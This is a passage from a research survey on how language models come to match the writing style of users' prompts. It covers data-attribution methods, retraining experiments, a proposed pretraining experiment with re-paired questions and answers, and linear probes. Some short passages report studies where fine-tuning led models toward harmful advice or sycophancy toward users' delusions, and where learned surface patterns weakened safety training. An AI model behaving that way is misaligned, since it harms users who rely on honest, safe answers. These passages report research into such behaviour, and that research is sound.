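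The models had the architecture of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The researchers trained them on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. To study facts, they also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Scoring every sentence would have taken too much computation, so they ranked samples of about 5 million sentences.

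The researchers ranked the sentences by their influence on the correct test sentence minus their influence on its incorrect counterpart. The table gives results for the largest models. Recovery is the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that contained the removed property, for the best of the three methods. The comparison is with BM25, a standard search method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight.

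| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, property removed | Best recovery | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% | Lower |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | At most 51% | Lower |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | At most 51% | About the same |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% | 100% |
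| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% | Lower |

K-FAC did best on all four constructions, and TrackStar did best on facts. GradSim was consistently the weakest, so accounting for the rest of the corpus helps.

Word matching with BM25 beat every influence method on "himself" and "herself" because the two test sentences differ only in that word, so searching for it is enough. A style association has no single word to search for, which makes BM25 a weaker baseline but also makes the property harder to isolate. The result for questions beginning with "which" is less informative than the others because even the full model scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

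The sentences that lacked the property were often relevant anyway. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help the model learn which pronoun goes with "boy". So at 30% recovery, a reader of the top ten would mostly find indirect support, but the other 70% weren't necessarily errors. The same could happen with style. A casual diary entry might teach the model that casual sentences follow one another, and the model might apply this when it answers a casual question.

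Subtracting the influence on the incorrect sentence was essential for the constructions with "anymore" and "himself". For the other two constructions and for facts, the influence on the correct sentence alone gave a similar ranking. Subtraction matters even more for the association score, because a casual reply can become more likely for many reasons unrelated to the question.

The recovery rates may not carry over to current models. The models studied were small, and each training run used a single random seed. The researchers also chose properties that a model plausibly learns from specific sentences.

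### Attributing style and concepts

One method has a published test on style. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the usual question and ask how training on an output would affect the model's loss on its training text. Their method, DABGO, makes two copies of the model. Ten small training steps make one copy more likely to produce the output, and ten steps in the opposite direction make the other less likely to. Each training passage $x$ then gets the score

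$$|\ell(x, \theta_-) - \ell(x, \theta_+)|,$$

the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies.

The stylistic test used a small GPT-2-style model trained on 2 million tokens of books from Project Gutenberg. The model continued sentences by various authors and was then trained for one step on the highest-scoring passages. The test measured the percentage change in the probability of the continuation after that step.

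| Method for choosing passages | Change with the top passage | Change with the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.9% | 42.8% |
| TrackStar | 61.7% | 60.6% |
| BM25 | 75.7% | 104.4% |
| Gecko, a text-embedding model | 127.5% | 258.5% |
| DABGO | 98.3% | 470.7% |

DABGO did best with 20 passages, but even random ones changed the probability by over 40%. On a larger Wikipedia corpus, random passages changed it by less than 10%, so the Gutenberg model was evidently easy to disturb. Berdoz and colleagues also retrained the Gutenberg model without the top 20, 50 or 100 passages for four continuations. Removing the passages DABGO chose raised the loss more than removing those the other methods chose. This is better evidence, though it comes from only four cases.

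It is less clear whether DABGO detected style. In the published example, the prompt comes from *His Sombre Rivals*, a novel by Edward P. Roe, and the model continues it with a first-person account of a battle. The top passage is a first-person account of a battle from the same novel. It shares the prompt's author, book and subject as well as its style, so any of these could explain the match. The test also attributes only a single output. Attributing an association would require training one copy to raise the association score and the other to lower it. It would also require dropping the absolute value, which hides whether a passage strengthens or weakens the association.

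Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, attribute something more general than one output. They start with a concept vector $\mathbf{v}$, a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait. The quantity to attribute is how far the activation $a(x)$ for a test input extends in that direction:

$$\phi(\theta) = \mathbf{v}^\top a(x; \theta).$$

The rest of the influence formula stays the same. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mixtures of harmless and harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, which can make a model behave badly in general. They then removed the examples with the highest influence scores and trained again. This reduced the bad behavior more when the scores measured influence on the concept than when they measured influence on an output.

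In one of their examples, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. Attributing the answer to training data turned up examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while attributing the trait turned up examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. Attributing a casual reply about bread would have the same problem, and attributing a vector for casual writing might avoid it.

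But tracing that vector alone would mostly lead to casual text. To find documents that connect input style to output style, one could measure casualness at the start of the replies to a sloppy question and a carefully written version of the same question, then trace the difference in casualness to training documents.

Kowal and colleagues also tried a shortcut that skips the gradients and scores each example by its own activation along the vector. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method. On a real set of assistant conversations, training on the safest 5% by this measure gave the same instruction-following score as training on all of them, with less harmful behavior. The shortcut would be useless for tracing a style association because it measures how casual a document is, so it would score a diary high and a careful question with a careful answer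 low. The experiments covered only fine-tuning data, and finding a few bad examples among thousands is much easier than searching a pretraining corpus.

### How far the methods agree

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate embedding models and shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models on five datasets each, then used every method to score 1,000 training documents for each of the 35 resulting models.

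Rankings from different families had little in common. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods in the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between shared words and embeddings. Even within the gradient family, rankings that used an approximate inverse Hessian had almost no average correlation with those from plain gradients, although the pairwise predictions remained accurate. This accuracy doesn't show that the rankings agree, because the test fits a new weight for every query and would count an exactly reversed ranking as perfectly predictable.

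The methods disagree partly because they estimate different things. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) shows this on two image datasets with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Replacing the loss on a query with the model's raw score for the answer lowered $\tau$ to 0.408 and 0.501. The response that the inverse Hessian predicts, in which the model settles at a new minimum, was nearly unrelated to the response after one training step, with $\tau$ at 0.043 and 0.058.

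This affects how we should read the evaluations by Chang and colleagues and by Berdoz and colleagues, which judged documents mainly by the effect of one extra training step. One step of training on a document can have a large effect on a finished model even if the model would have learned the same thing without that document.

Chang and colleagues also found that the documents that state a fact are not necessarily the ones that affect the model most. BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated the fact, yet one training step on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for BM25's. Similarly, an exchange in which the reply clearly matches the prompt's style may have had little effect on the model's style associations, and a document that did influence them may not look like an example of matching.

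### Signs of a misleading ranking

The ranking may reflect **surface overlap**, meaning that the documents share the query's topic or wording. A top list that changes from bread to phones when the twin prompts do suggests this, as does a BM25 list that is much the same. Common words can cause overlap as well as rare ones. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues traced toxic output in a small model and found that shared function words distorted the scores of whole documents. Their solution included subtracting the gradients of non-toxic queries. The problem is harder in style research because function words are often what the experimenter is measuring.

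A few documents may rank highly for every query, even unrelated ones. They tend to be long or repetitive, because their gradients add up over many tokens. When Chang and colleagues searched their full corpus without dividing by length, they almost never found a passage that stated the fact in the query. Dividing by length can instead favor very short texts. In Sindlinger and colleagues' test on Wikipedia facts, 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Casual forum replies are often very short, so a normalized ranking may favor them regardless of their style. Comparing documents of similar length would show whether this is happening.

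A document can also score too low. Chang and colleagues suspect that when a model learns something early, the relevant gradients have nearly vanished by the end of training. OLMo could predict common sentence patterns by its first checkpoint, so a style association may form early too. Scoring documents at several checkpoints would help detect this.

**An effect can be spread over many documents.** If an association of 0.8 came equally from a million forum threads, removing the top thousand would lower it by only about 0.0008. Signs of a spread-out effect are that scores decline slowly down the list and that the behavior persists after the top documents are removed. In the toxicity experiment, removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxic output by no more than 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. *Attributing Learned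 Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) similarly finds that no small set of examples was critical for learning a concept.

The latent-source account predicts this kind of spread, because every document with a consistent style helps the model learn to infer a source. If so, it makes more sense to attribute the association to whole forums or registers than to individual documents. Matlin and colleagues point out that the sum of the documents' scores need not equal the effect of removing the group, so adding up the scores may not be enough.

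**Retraining noise.** Training the same model twice on the same data gives two different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the documents are partly random. Removing one document can easily have a smaller effect than the difference between the two runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore propose predicting how a change in the data would affect the whole range of results over many runs. Researchers can check a ranking of documents by calculating it on several models that differ only in their random seeds, as Dai and colleagues did with five. If a document ranks highly in only one run, its rank is probably weak evidence of where the association comes from.

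## How to test the link by changing the training data

Attribution methods predict what would happen if someone changed a model's training text. A more direct test is to change the text, train a second model on it and compare the two models. If the first model learned its style association from certain text, a model trained without that text should have a weaker association or none.

Counting pairs in the corpus can show that two things are correlated, but not whether one depends on the other. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) gives the example of imaginary restaurant reviews in which pizza usually gets praise and sushi usually gets criticism. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive review, but changing "pizza" to "sushi" in "The pizza was not too greasy" wouldn't change the sentiment. By contrast, adding "not" to a sentence does change its sentiment, but if "not" is equally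 common in positive and negative reviews, it has no overall correlation with sentiment.

Similarly, a question's style can predict the answer's style without affecting it, as the contraction example showed. A table of pairs can also fail to show a pattern that a model could learn. If casual questions got casual answers about hobbies but especially careful answers about medicine, the two patterns could cancel out in the table.

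### Removing, adding and re-pairing

Testing the link by removing exchanges in which a casual question gets a casual answer could teach the model the opposite association. In the earlier table of 1,000 pairs, 265 had a contraction in both the question and the answer. Removing them leaves 185 questions with a contraction, and none of their answers contains one, while 34% of the answers to the other questions do. The conditional difference changes from 0.25 to −0.34.

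Removing only 171 of the 265 would bring the difference to about zero. But the share of answers with a contraction would fall from 45% to 34%, so the new model would probably write more formally to everyone. It would also have less text to learn from.

Adding documents to the training data tests whether a kind of text can produce a behavior, not whether it did so in an existing model. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) replaced 0.09% of the pretraining text of a small OLMo 2 model with synthetic math problems, and the model became significantly better at such problems than the standard version. This shows that a tiny share of the text can matter, but not where the standard version got the ability it already had. The same limitation applies to the experiment in which researchers added preference pairs to DPO data to reward dialect matching.

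Re-pairing keeps every question and every answer but changes which answer follows which question. A model trained on the re-paired data therefore sees the same words, equally often, as a model trained on the original data, and only the pairing of styles differs.

Researchers have used similar designs for other purposes. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited* (2025) compares models trained on speech to children with models trained on the same speech with its word order shuffled, which holds the amount of data constant. *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024) shuffles the utterances within each conversation, which keeps every utterance but separates remarks from their replies. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) finds pairs of phrases in the same stretch of text where training on the first makes the second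 easier to predict. It then disrupts those pairs in the pretraining data to measure how much in-context learning depends on them.

### Why removal can miss the cause

Removal tests are also limited because a model can learn a pattern without seeing examples of it. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes training models on text with every sentence containing a certain grammatical construction removed. The models usually handled the construction nearly as well as models trained on the full text, so they must have learned it from indirect evidence in the remaining sentences.

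Dai and colleagues looked for that indirect evidence in October 2026. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they used influence functions to rank the sentences of a Wikipedia corpus and excluded those that contained the phenomenon. They then took the 60,000 highest-ranked remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus. One test item checks whether a model prefers "themselves" to "itself" in a sentence where a relative clause separates the pronoun from the noun it refers to, "patients". The indirect evidence for this item includes "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has no relative clause.

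They then retrained their 67-million-parameter models without those sentences. Accuracy fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This happened for all 15 phenomena and all five starting points, and the extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

Five of the phenomena were common enough to compare indirect with direct evidence. Removing 60,000 indirect sentences hurt performance more than removing 60,000 random sentences that contained the phenomenon. Many other direct examples stayed in the corpus, so this doesn't show that direct evidence is unimportant. Nobody checked a sample by hand, so some of the "indirect" sentences may be direct examples that the filters missed.

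A model retrained on a corpus with every casual exchange removed might still answer casual questions casually, perhaps because of diaries and other single-author text. This result wouldn't show whether the exchanges mattered in the original model. They could have been the main source of the link there, with the other text producing it only in their absence.

Re-pairing is less vulnerable because it gives the model evidence against the association. Re-paired text repeatedly matches casual questions with careful answers, so a model trained on it would make worse predictions if it relied on documents generally being consistent in style.

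### Tying sentence patterns to subjects

In the most relevant training experiment so far, *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models learn a link between the grammatical pattern of a prompt and the subject area of the answer. They built 21,606 training examples from facts in Wikipedia, such as the country a city is in or the genre of a work. Each kind of fact had its own sequence of parts of speech. For example, every sentence about countries had the pattern of "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They kept the wording vague so that it would not reveal whether the answer should be a country or a genre.

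They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on these sentences and asked them to supply the last word. The test used five kinds of prompt: the exact training wording, a version with synonyms, one with antonyms, one with random words of the same parts of speech, and a paraphrase with a different pattern. Each prompt used either the usual pattern for its subject or another subject's pattern. The table gives the instruction-tuned models' accuracy in these two cases, in that order.

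| Prompt | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

With the usual pattern, replacing key words with their opposites hardly changed the answers. Switching to another subject's pattern roughly halved accuracy, even with the same city and country. The base models behaved similarly. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to follow the pattern, sometimes over the meaning.

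The models clearly learned to use the form of the sentence, but it would be an overstatement to say that form overrode meaning. The wording was vague, so the pattern was the main clue to which kind of fact to give. A model that has learned to answer a certain pattern with a genre isn't obviously wrong to stop answering "France" when Paris appears in that pattern. The pattern was also not enough on its own, as accuracy with random words never rose above 0.27. A useful control would be a re-pairing test, which the main experiment doesn't include, in which a model is trained on the same facts with the patterns assigned to them at random.

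They also looked for the effect in existing models, using prompts from FlanV2, a collection of tasks with fixed templates that is part of OLMo 2's post-training data. For each item, they counted a template as "in-domain" if the model answered correctly with its exact wording and as "cross-domain" if it didn't. They then changed the wording. On tweet sentiment classification, when the template was reworded with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 in-domain and 0.48 cross-domain. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 in both.

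This test would produce a gap between in-domain and cross-domain scores even without any learned link. A model that had never trained on the templates would score 0.85 in-domain and 0.15 cross-domain if it answered half of the items correctly for unrelated reasons and got the same result 85% of the time when a synonym replaced a word. OLMo-2-7B also scored only 0.46 in-domain with antonyms and 0.15 with random words. By the paper's own criteria, these scores suggest reliance on particular words at least as much as reliance on grammar. For GPT-4o and Llama 4, nobody outside the companies can confirm that the training data included FlanV2.

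Shaib and colleagues also report that learned associations of this kind can make a model's safety training less reliable.

### Which of two correlated features a model learns

The style of a question usually correlates with its topic, its length and the site it came from. A model could learn to predict casual answers from any of these. In 2026, researchers measured which of two such features a model learns when the training data doesn't distinguish them.

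For instance, they trained Qwen3-1.7B to sort passages into two classes, one always code with Spanish text and the other always English prose. They then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. The model sorted these by language, which suggests that language was the "stronger" feature. They repeated this for 663 pairs of features, drawn from a set of 37 that included formal wording, sentence complexity and passive voice. For each pair, they trained the model on both ways of matching the two features' values.

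The results were regular enough to give every feature a single strength $s$, much like a chess rating. If $D_{AB}$ is how strongly the model follows feature $A$ over feature $B$ on the test passages, as an average log-odds, then

$$D_{AB} \approx s_A - s_B.$$

A difference of 5, for example, means odds of about 150 to 1 in favor of following $A$. Strengths calculated without a given pair predicted that pair's winner 92.4% of the time. Written language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features, while lying and sycophancy were among the weakest.

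The regularity has limits. The model learned mood when confident passages were always happy and hedged ones always sad, but it learned confidence when the researchers reversed the pairing. An AI system carried out most of the work, and the main author thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong. Most of the experiments involved sorting passages, but when the researchers trained models to behave differently on the two classes, for example by being cheerful or gloomy, the models used the same feature as in sorting for every pair in which one feature was clearly stronger.

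A corpus can therefore contain a real correlation between question style and answer style without the model learning it as a rule about style. If topic is the stronger feature, the model may learn that questions about phones get casual answers, and twin prompts about the same phone would then get similar replies despite their different styles. Counterexamples, such as careful questions about phones with careful answers, help the model separate the two features. In these experiments, the number of counterexamples mattered more than their share of the data.

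### What fine-tuning shows about earlier training

Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, so most experiments that change the training data start from an already trained model. Some of these experiments reveal associations the model already had.

In one such experiment, a researcher had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. After fine-tuning on the rewritten excerpts, GPT-4.1 gave significantly more authoritarian answers on the Political Compass, a questionnaire about political views. In a check for political content, GPT-4o-mini rated nearly all of the rewritten excerpts as neutral, and more of the rest as left-wing than right-wing. A smaller shift remained when half of the training excerpts were in Wallace's original words.

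Nothing in the excerpts recommends authoritarian politics, so GPT-4.1 probably already associated Trump's style with such views. But this association is between style and opinions, and a model could recognize someone as distinctive as Trump without having any general rule about casual or formal writing. The same model also wrote the excerpts and rated their politics, so it may have missed a slant of its own. Having it rewrite the essay in the style of a different, equally distinctive person would show how much of the shift was specific to Trump.

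Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, ran related experiments with more controls. In one, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on accurate answers about food safety, rewritten in the voice of a wellness magazine. The model's resistance to users' dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another, they trained it on 200 questions about economics with right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers. The right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on most other topics, and the left-leaning ones moved it to the left. This happened both with dry academic prose and with the same answers rephrased in a chatbot's usual tone, so the content seems to have mattered more than the style here.

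They also put five of the training examples into the prompt of the original model. Its answers shifted in the same direction as after fine-tuning, but by less. Prompting doesn't change a model's parameters, so this is better evidence that the association existed before fine-tuning. This test can't show whether the association arose in pretraining or post-training, because GPT-4.1 had already been through both.

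The size of a shift after fine-tuning is a poor measure of how strong the earlier association was. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared how often fine-tuned models show a trait on the kind of task they trained on, $p_\text{in}$, with how often they show it elsewhere, $p_\text{out}$. Across many training settings, the two rates approximately follow a line

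$$\Phi^{-1}(p_\text{out}) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_\text{in}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching point on a bell curve. Suppose $a = -1$ and $b = 1$. A short training run that produces the trait in 50% of replies on the training task would produce it in 16% of replies elsewhere. A longer run that reaches 84% on the training task would reach 50% elsewhere. The model's earlier associations are the same in both cases. Training only the later layers can also change the slope $b$.

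Even the direction of a shift can be hard to interpret. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) predicted that a model trained to like teams from the American coasts would become more liberal, and one trained to like Southern teams more conservative. The models' political answers changed, but the paper found no clear reason why they changed in the ways they did. Explanations based on associations with Trump or wellness magazines in the pretraining text may therefore seem more certain than they are, because people usually propose them after they know the result.

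Fine-tuning can also create an association, as it did in the experiment with sentence patterns. That shows what a model can learn from suitable data, but the model's pretraining text may have contained nothing similar.

### The closest published experiment

Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *PersonaFactory*, come closest to testing the pairing of styles. They took 79,817 conversations between users and assistants, rewrote the users' messages in the styles of invented people, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter base model called Apertus on four versions:

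- the original conversations
- the original messages with newly generated replies
- the rewritten messages with the original replies
- the rewritten messages with new replies written for that user

They then sent 300 new requests, each written in the styles of 12 people, to the models trained on the first and last versions of the data. For each request, they calculated the correlation between the formality of the message and that of the reply. The correlation was 0.463 for the model trained on rewritten messages with matching replies, and 0.378 for the model trained on the originals. For emoji, the correlations were 0.392 and 0.125, respectively.

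So changing the training conversations changed how closely the model matches its users' style. But the first and last versions differ in their messages, their replies and how the two are paired, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the pairing. The version with rewritten messages and original replies would help, because it breaks some of the original pairing. Doan and colleagues found that the model trained on this version followed instructions less well than the model trained on the originals, but they don't report how closely it matched its users' style.

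The pairing has to be measured in the data, because data designed to encourage matching may not do so. In a side experiment, a model wrote replies to the rewritten messages either with a description of the user, which might be expected to increase matching, or without one. For Llama, the formality correlation was 0.37 after training on replies written with the description and 0.51 after training on replies written without it. Each figure comes from a single training run.

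### The re-pairing experiment

No published experiment appears to have re-paired the styles of questions and answers in pretraining text. The following is a proposal for one.

Start with exchanges from forums and help sites that predate chatbots. Remove quoted text and anything that names the site, and label the style of each question and answer separately. Then group questions that ask nearly the same thing, such as several people's questions about why bread dough rises twice, so that an answer to one also answers the others. The groups should include questions from different sites. From these exchanges, build four versions of the corpus, each of which contains every question and every answer exactly once:

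1. **As found.** Every question keeps its own answer.
2. **Same-style swap.** Every question gets another answer from its group, in the same style as the original one.
3. **Shuffled within sites.** Answers move at random among the questions in a group that come from the same site.
4. **Shuffled across sites.** Answers move at random among all the questions in a group.

The same-style swap controls for the damage done by moving answers. Moving an answer breaks its references to details in the original question, and a model might learn less in general from slightly mismatched exchanges. The fairest comparison is therefore between the same-style swap and the shuffle across sites.

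The experimenter should count the pairs again after shuffling, because shuffling within groups leaves differences between groups in place. For example, if phone questions and their answers are both unusually casual, a correlation will remain across the corpus. To remove it, the experimenter should leave out exchanges until the overall difference is close to zero, and leave the same ones out of every version.

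The count also gives a target for the association score. If a model predicted contractions exactly as often as they occur after each kind of question, its score for that one choice would equal the log odds ratio of the counts, which for the earlier table of 1,000 pairs is

$$\log \frac{265 \times 365}{185 \times 185} \approx 1.04.$$

Fully shuffled pairs would give zero, and a corpus with half of its pairs shuffled would give about 0.51. Averaged over a ten-token reply with one such choice, the values would be 0.10 for the unshuffled corpus, 0 for the fully shuffled one and 0.05 for the half-shuffled one. A steady decline as more pairs are shuffled would be more convincing than a single difference.

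Models with about 180 million parameters, each trained on 10 billion tokens, should be large enough for a first attempt. A tenth of the tokens could come from the exchanges and the rest from ordinary articles and other single-author pages, which would be the same in every version. The training data must exclude other forum threads, interviews and instruction data, because they would reintroduce the natural pairing.

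*The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), which proposes a different pretraining experiment, estimates that training three models with a billion parameters each on 100 billion tokens each would take 3,100 hours on an H100, a common AI training processor. If training time grows in proportion to parameters times tokens, each of the smaller models would take about 19 hours. Four versions with five random starting points each would take about 370 hours, though small models often use the hardware less efficiently. Dai and colleagues' experiment took about 5,700 hours.

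The versions should share the same five sets of starting parameters and the same order of questions, so that each re-paired model has a direct counterpart. If re-pairing had no effect, the probability of the score falling in all five comparisons would be 1 in 32.

The twins used as test prompts should cover topics absent from the exchanges, and the casual replies should use casual features that the prompts lack. The table gives the association score that each explanation predicts under these conditions, before any post-training.

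| Explanation | As found or same-style swap | Shuffled within sites | Shuffled across sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent source, learned from exchanges | Positive | About as high | Near zero |
| People adapting to whoever they answer | Positive | Near zero | Near zero |
| Consistency learned from single-author text | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Copying recent tokens | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |
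| Rewards in post-training | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |

Real results may fall between these rows. For example, if the score drops by a third when the answers move within sites and disappears when they move across sites, that would suggest that adaptation contributes about a third of the score and differences between sites contribute the rest. If copying is responsible, the score should become positive in every version once the test replies share casual features with the prompts.

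The table leaves out inference about the user because a model could also learn that from the exchanges, and its score would then fall as it would with a latent source. The earlier test with questions in learner's English would help distinguish the two.

If every score is near zero, the models may be too small to learn any pairing. To check this, a fifth version can pair casual questions with careful answers, and careful questions with casual answers, wherever the groups allow. If the models can learn from pairing, the score for this version should be negative.

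A positive result would show that the pairing of styles in such text can teach a model to match its output style to the input style, and that the model doesn't learn this from the rest of its corpus. Applying the result to a much larger model would still require assuming that it learns in a similar way. Training an existing large model further on re-paired text would take less compute than training a new one from scratch, but it would test whether new data can weaken an existing association, not where that association came from.

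An experimenter can also use the same models to test whether an association survives post-training, by putting the as-found and shuffled models through identical supervised fine-tuning and DPO and then measuring them again. Both models would have the same chance to learn matching in post-training, so any consistent difference between them would have to come from the pairing in their pretraining text.

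## How to find the link inside the model

Retraining can show which training text causes a model to match styles, but not how the trained model does it. When a model answers the sloppy bread question casually, information about the question's style has to pass from the tokens of the prompt to those of the reply. Researchers can look for this information in the model's activations, the numbers a network calculates between input and output. A transformer processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, has 28 layers and 3,072 numbers in each list.

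The search has four steps:

1. Train a classifier to read the prompt's style from the activations.
2. Check that the classifier isn't reading the topic or the length instead.
3. Change the style information at the prompt's tokens only.
4. Let the model write its reply, and measure whether the reply's style has moved.

An accurate classifier shows only that the activations contain the information. To find out whether the reply depends on that information, the experimenter also has to change the activations.

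### Reading style with a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations while the model itself stays fixed. Given the activations $h$ at one layer, it estimates

$$P(\text{sloppy} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b),$$

where the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$.

To find out whether a probe has learned style or topic, one can test it on topics it wasn't trained on. A style probe trained on questions about bread, for example, should also work on questions about phones. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) instead varies the style. It trains probes to separate correct from incorrect medical answers in textbook prose, then tests them on the same kind of facts in other registers. The drop in performance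 measures how much the probes depended on textbook wording.

Twin prompts help with this too, but both twins have to go in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, a probe could learn from a sloppy prompt in the training set to label anything about bread as sloppy, then mislabel the careful twin in the test set, which would make its accuracy look too low. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which probes models for the direction of cause and effect, keeps paired prompts together for testing. It also trains probes on shuffled labels to measure how much accuracy on new prompts comes from chance, because a probe given thousands of numbers per prompt can fit almost any labels during training.

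Sloppy prompts are often shorter than careful ones, so length needs a separate check. The experimenter can train the probe on ordinary twins, then test it on long sloppy prompts and short careful ones. If the probe labels the long sloppy prompts as careful, it has learned to detect length.

### Hedged requests and plainer replies

Van Koevering and Field (2026) cover most of this procedure in *It's How You Ask*. They took 427 requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters from WildChat and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two ways. One version is more direct. The other has more hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), collective reference ("we") and expressive adjectives ("lovely"), all of which earlier research found to be more common in women's language. In this second version, "Write a cover letter for a UK Tourist Visa" becomes a question about whether the assistant could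 possibly help "us" out.

Four models answered the requests, and they generally answered the hedged versions more plainly. The table shows GPT-4's averages. The formality score is calculated from parts of speech, and the reading grade is the number of years of US schooling a reader needs to understand the reply. The reading grades come from a later run in which every request also included a name for the sign-off.

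| Document | Formality, hedged request | Formality, direct request | Reading grade, hedged request | Reading grade, direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 60.2 | 63.1 | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| Job applications | 66.0 | 67.7 | 13.3 | 13.7 |
| Resignation letters | 59.7 | 61.0 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

The differences are small, and those in the table for resignation letters are not statistically significant. Word count differed significantly only for GPT-4's emails, and that difference was no longer significant in the run with names, though the abstract also describes the replies as shorter. When GPT-4 compared the writers of 105 pairs of replies, mostly job applications, it rated them equally competent in 67 cases. It chose the reply to the direct request in 25 and the reply to the hedged one in 11.

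Part of the effect may come from what the hedged requests ask for. A person who writes "Let's compose an email together" is inviting a conversation. In the paper's example, the model answers such a request with "I'd be happy to help you compose an email" before it gives a draft, while the reply to the direct request starts with the subject line. The friendly opening is full of pronouns and verbs, which lower the formality score even if the two drafts are equally formal. Scoring only the drafts would show whether the opening contributes to the effect. Annotators also rated the hedged rewrites as less realistic, at 3.35 out of 5, compared with 4.33 for the direct rewrites and 4.37 for real requests.

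### Whether mirroring explains the effect

Van Koevering and Field tested whether GPT-4 was simply mirroring the style of its prompts. They predicted each reply's formality, politeness and confidence from the same quality in its prompt. The share of variation explained ($R^2$) ranged from about 0.1% to 8.1%. (The text gives 3.7% for the formality of emails, but the appendix gives 8.1%, which agrees with the regression coefficient in the appendix.) They concluded that simple mirroring can't account for the differences between replies.

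Most of the variation among replies comes from what the documents are about. Suppose topic alone makes formality vary with a standard deviation of 8 points. A difference of 2.9 points between the replies to twins, as in the emails, would account for only about 3% of the variation, even if it appeared in every pair. So $R^2$ can be low even if mirroring explains the whole difference between twins' replies.

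The convergence ratio is more informative. The two versions of the email requests differed by about 15 points of formality, and GPT-4's replies differed by 2.9 points in the same direction, so the ratio is $2.9/15 \approx 0.19$. This looks like ordinary style matching. The ratio is close to the 0.141 for formality in OLMo-2-7B after DPO, although the two studies measured formality differently.

Other results count against simple mirroring and suggest that GPT-4 matches some features of its prompts but ignores others. The hedged prompts contained between 7 and 60 times as much polite language as the direct ones, yet the politeness of the replies didn't differ significantly. Longer email requests got somewhat shorter replies. Some of the inserted features reappeared in the replies, with 1.5 hedges per email after hedged requests and 1.0 after direct ones, but this explained only part of the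 difference in complexity.

### What the probes found

Van Koevering and Field then trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For this experiment, they added "Sign off as" and a common man's or woman's name to every request, to compare the style of the request with an explicit sign of gender.

| What the probe had to tell apart | Best accuracy | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged and direct requests | 98.8% | 5 |
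| The same, with women's names only | 97.8% | 5 |
| The same, with men's names only | 97.6% | 7 |
| Women's and men's names | 71.7% | 5 |

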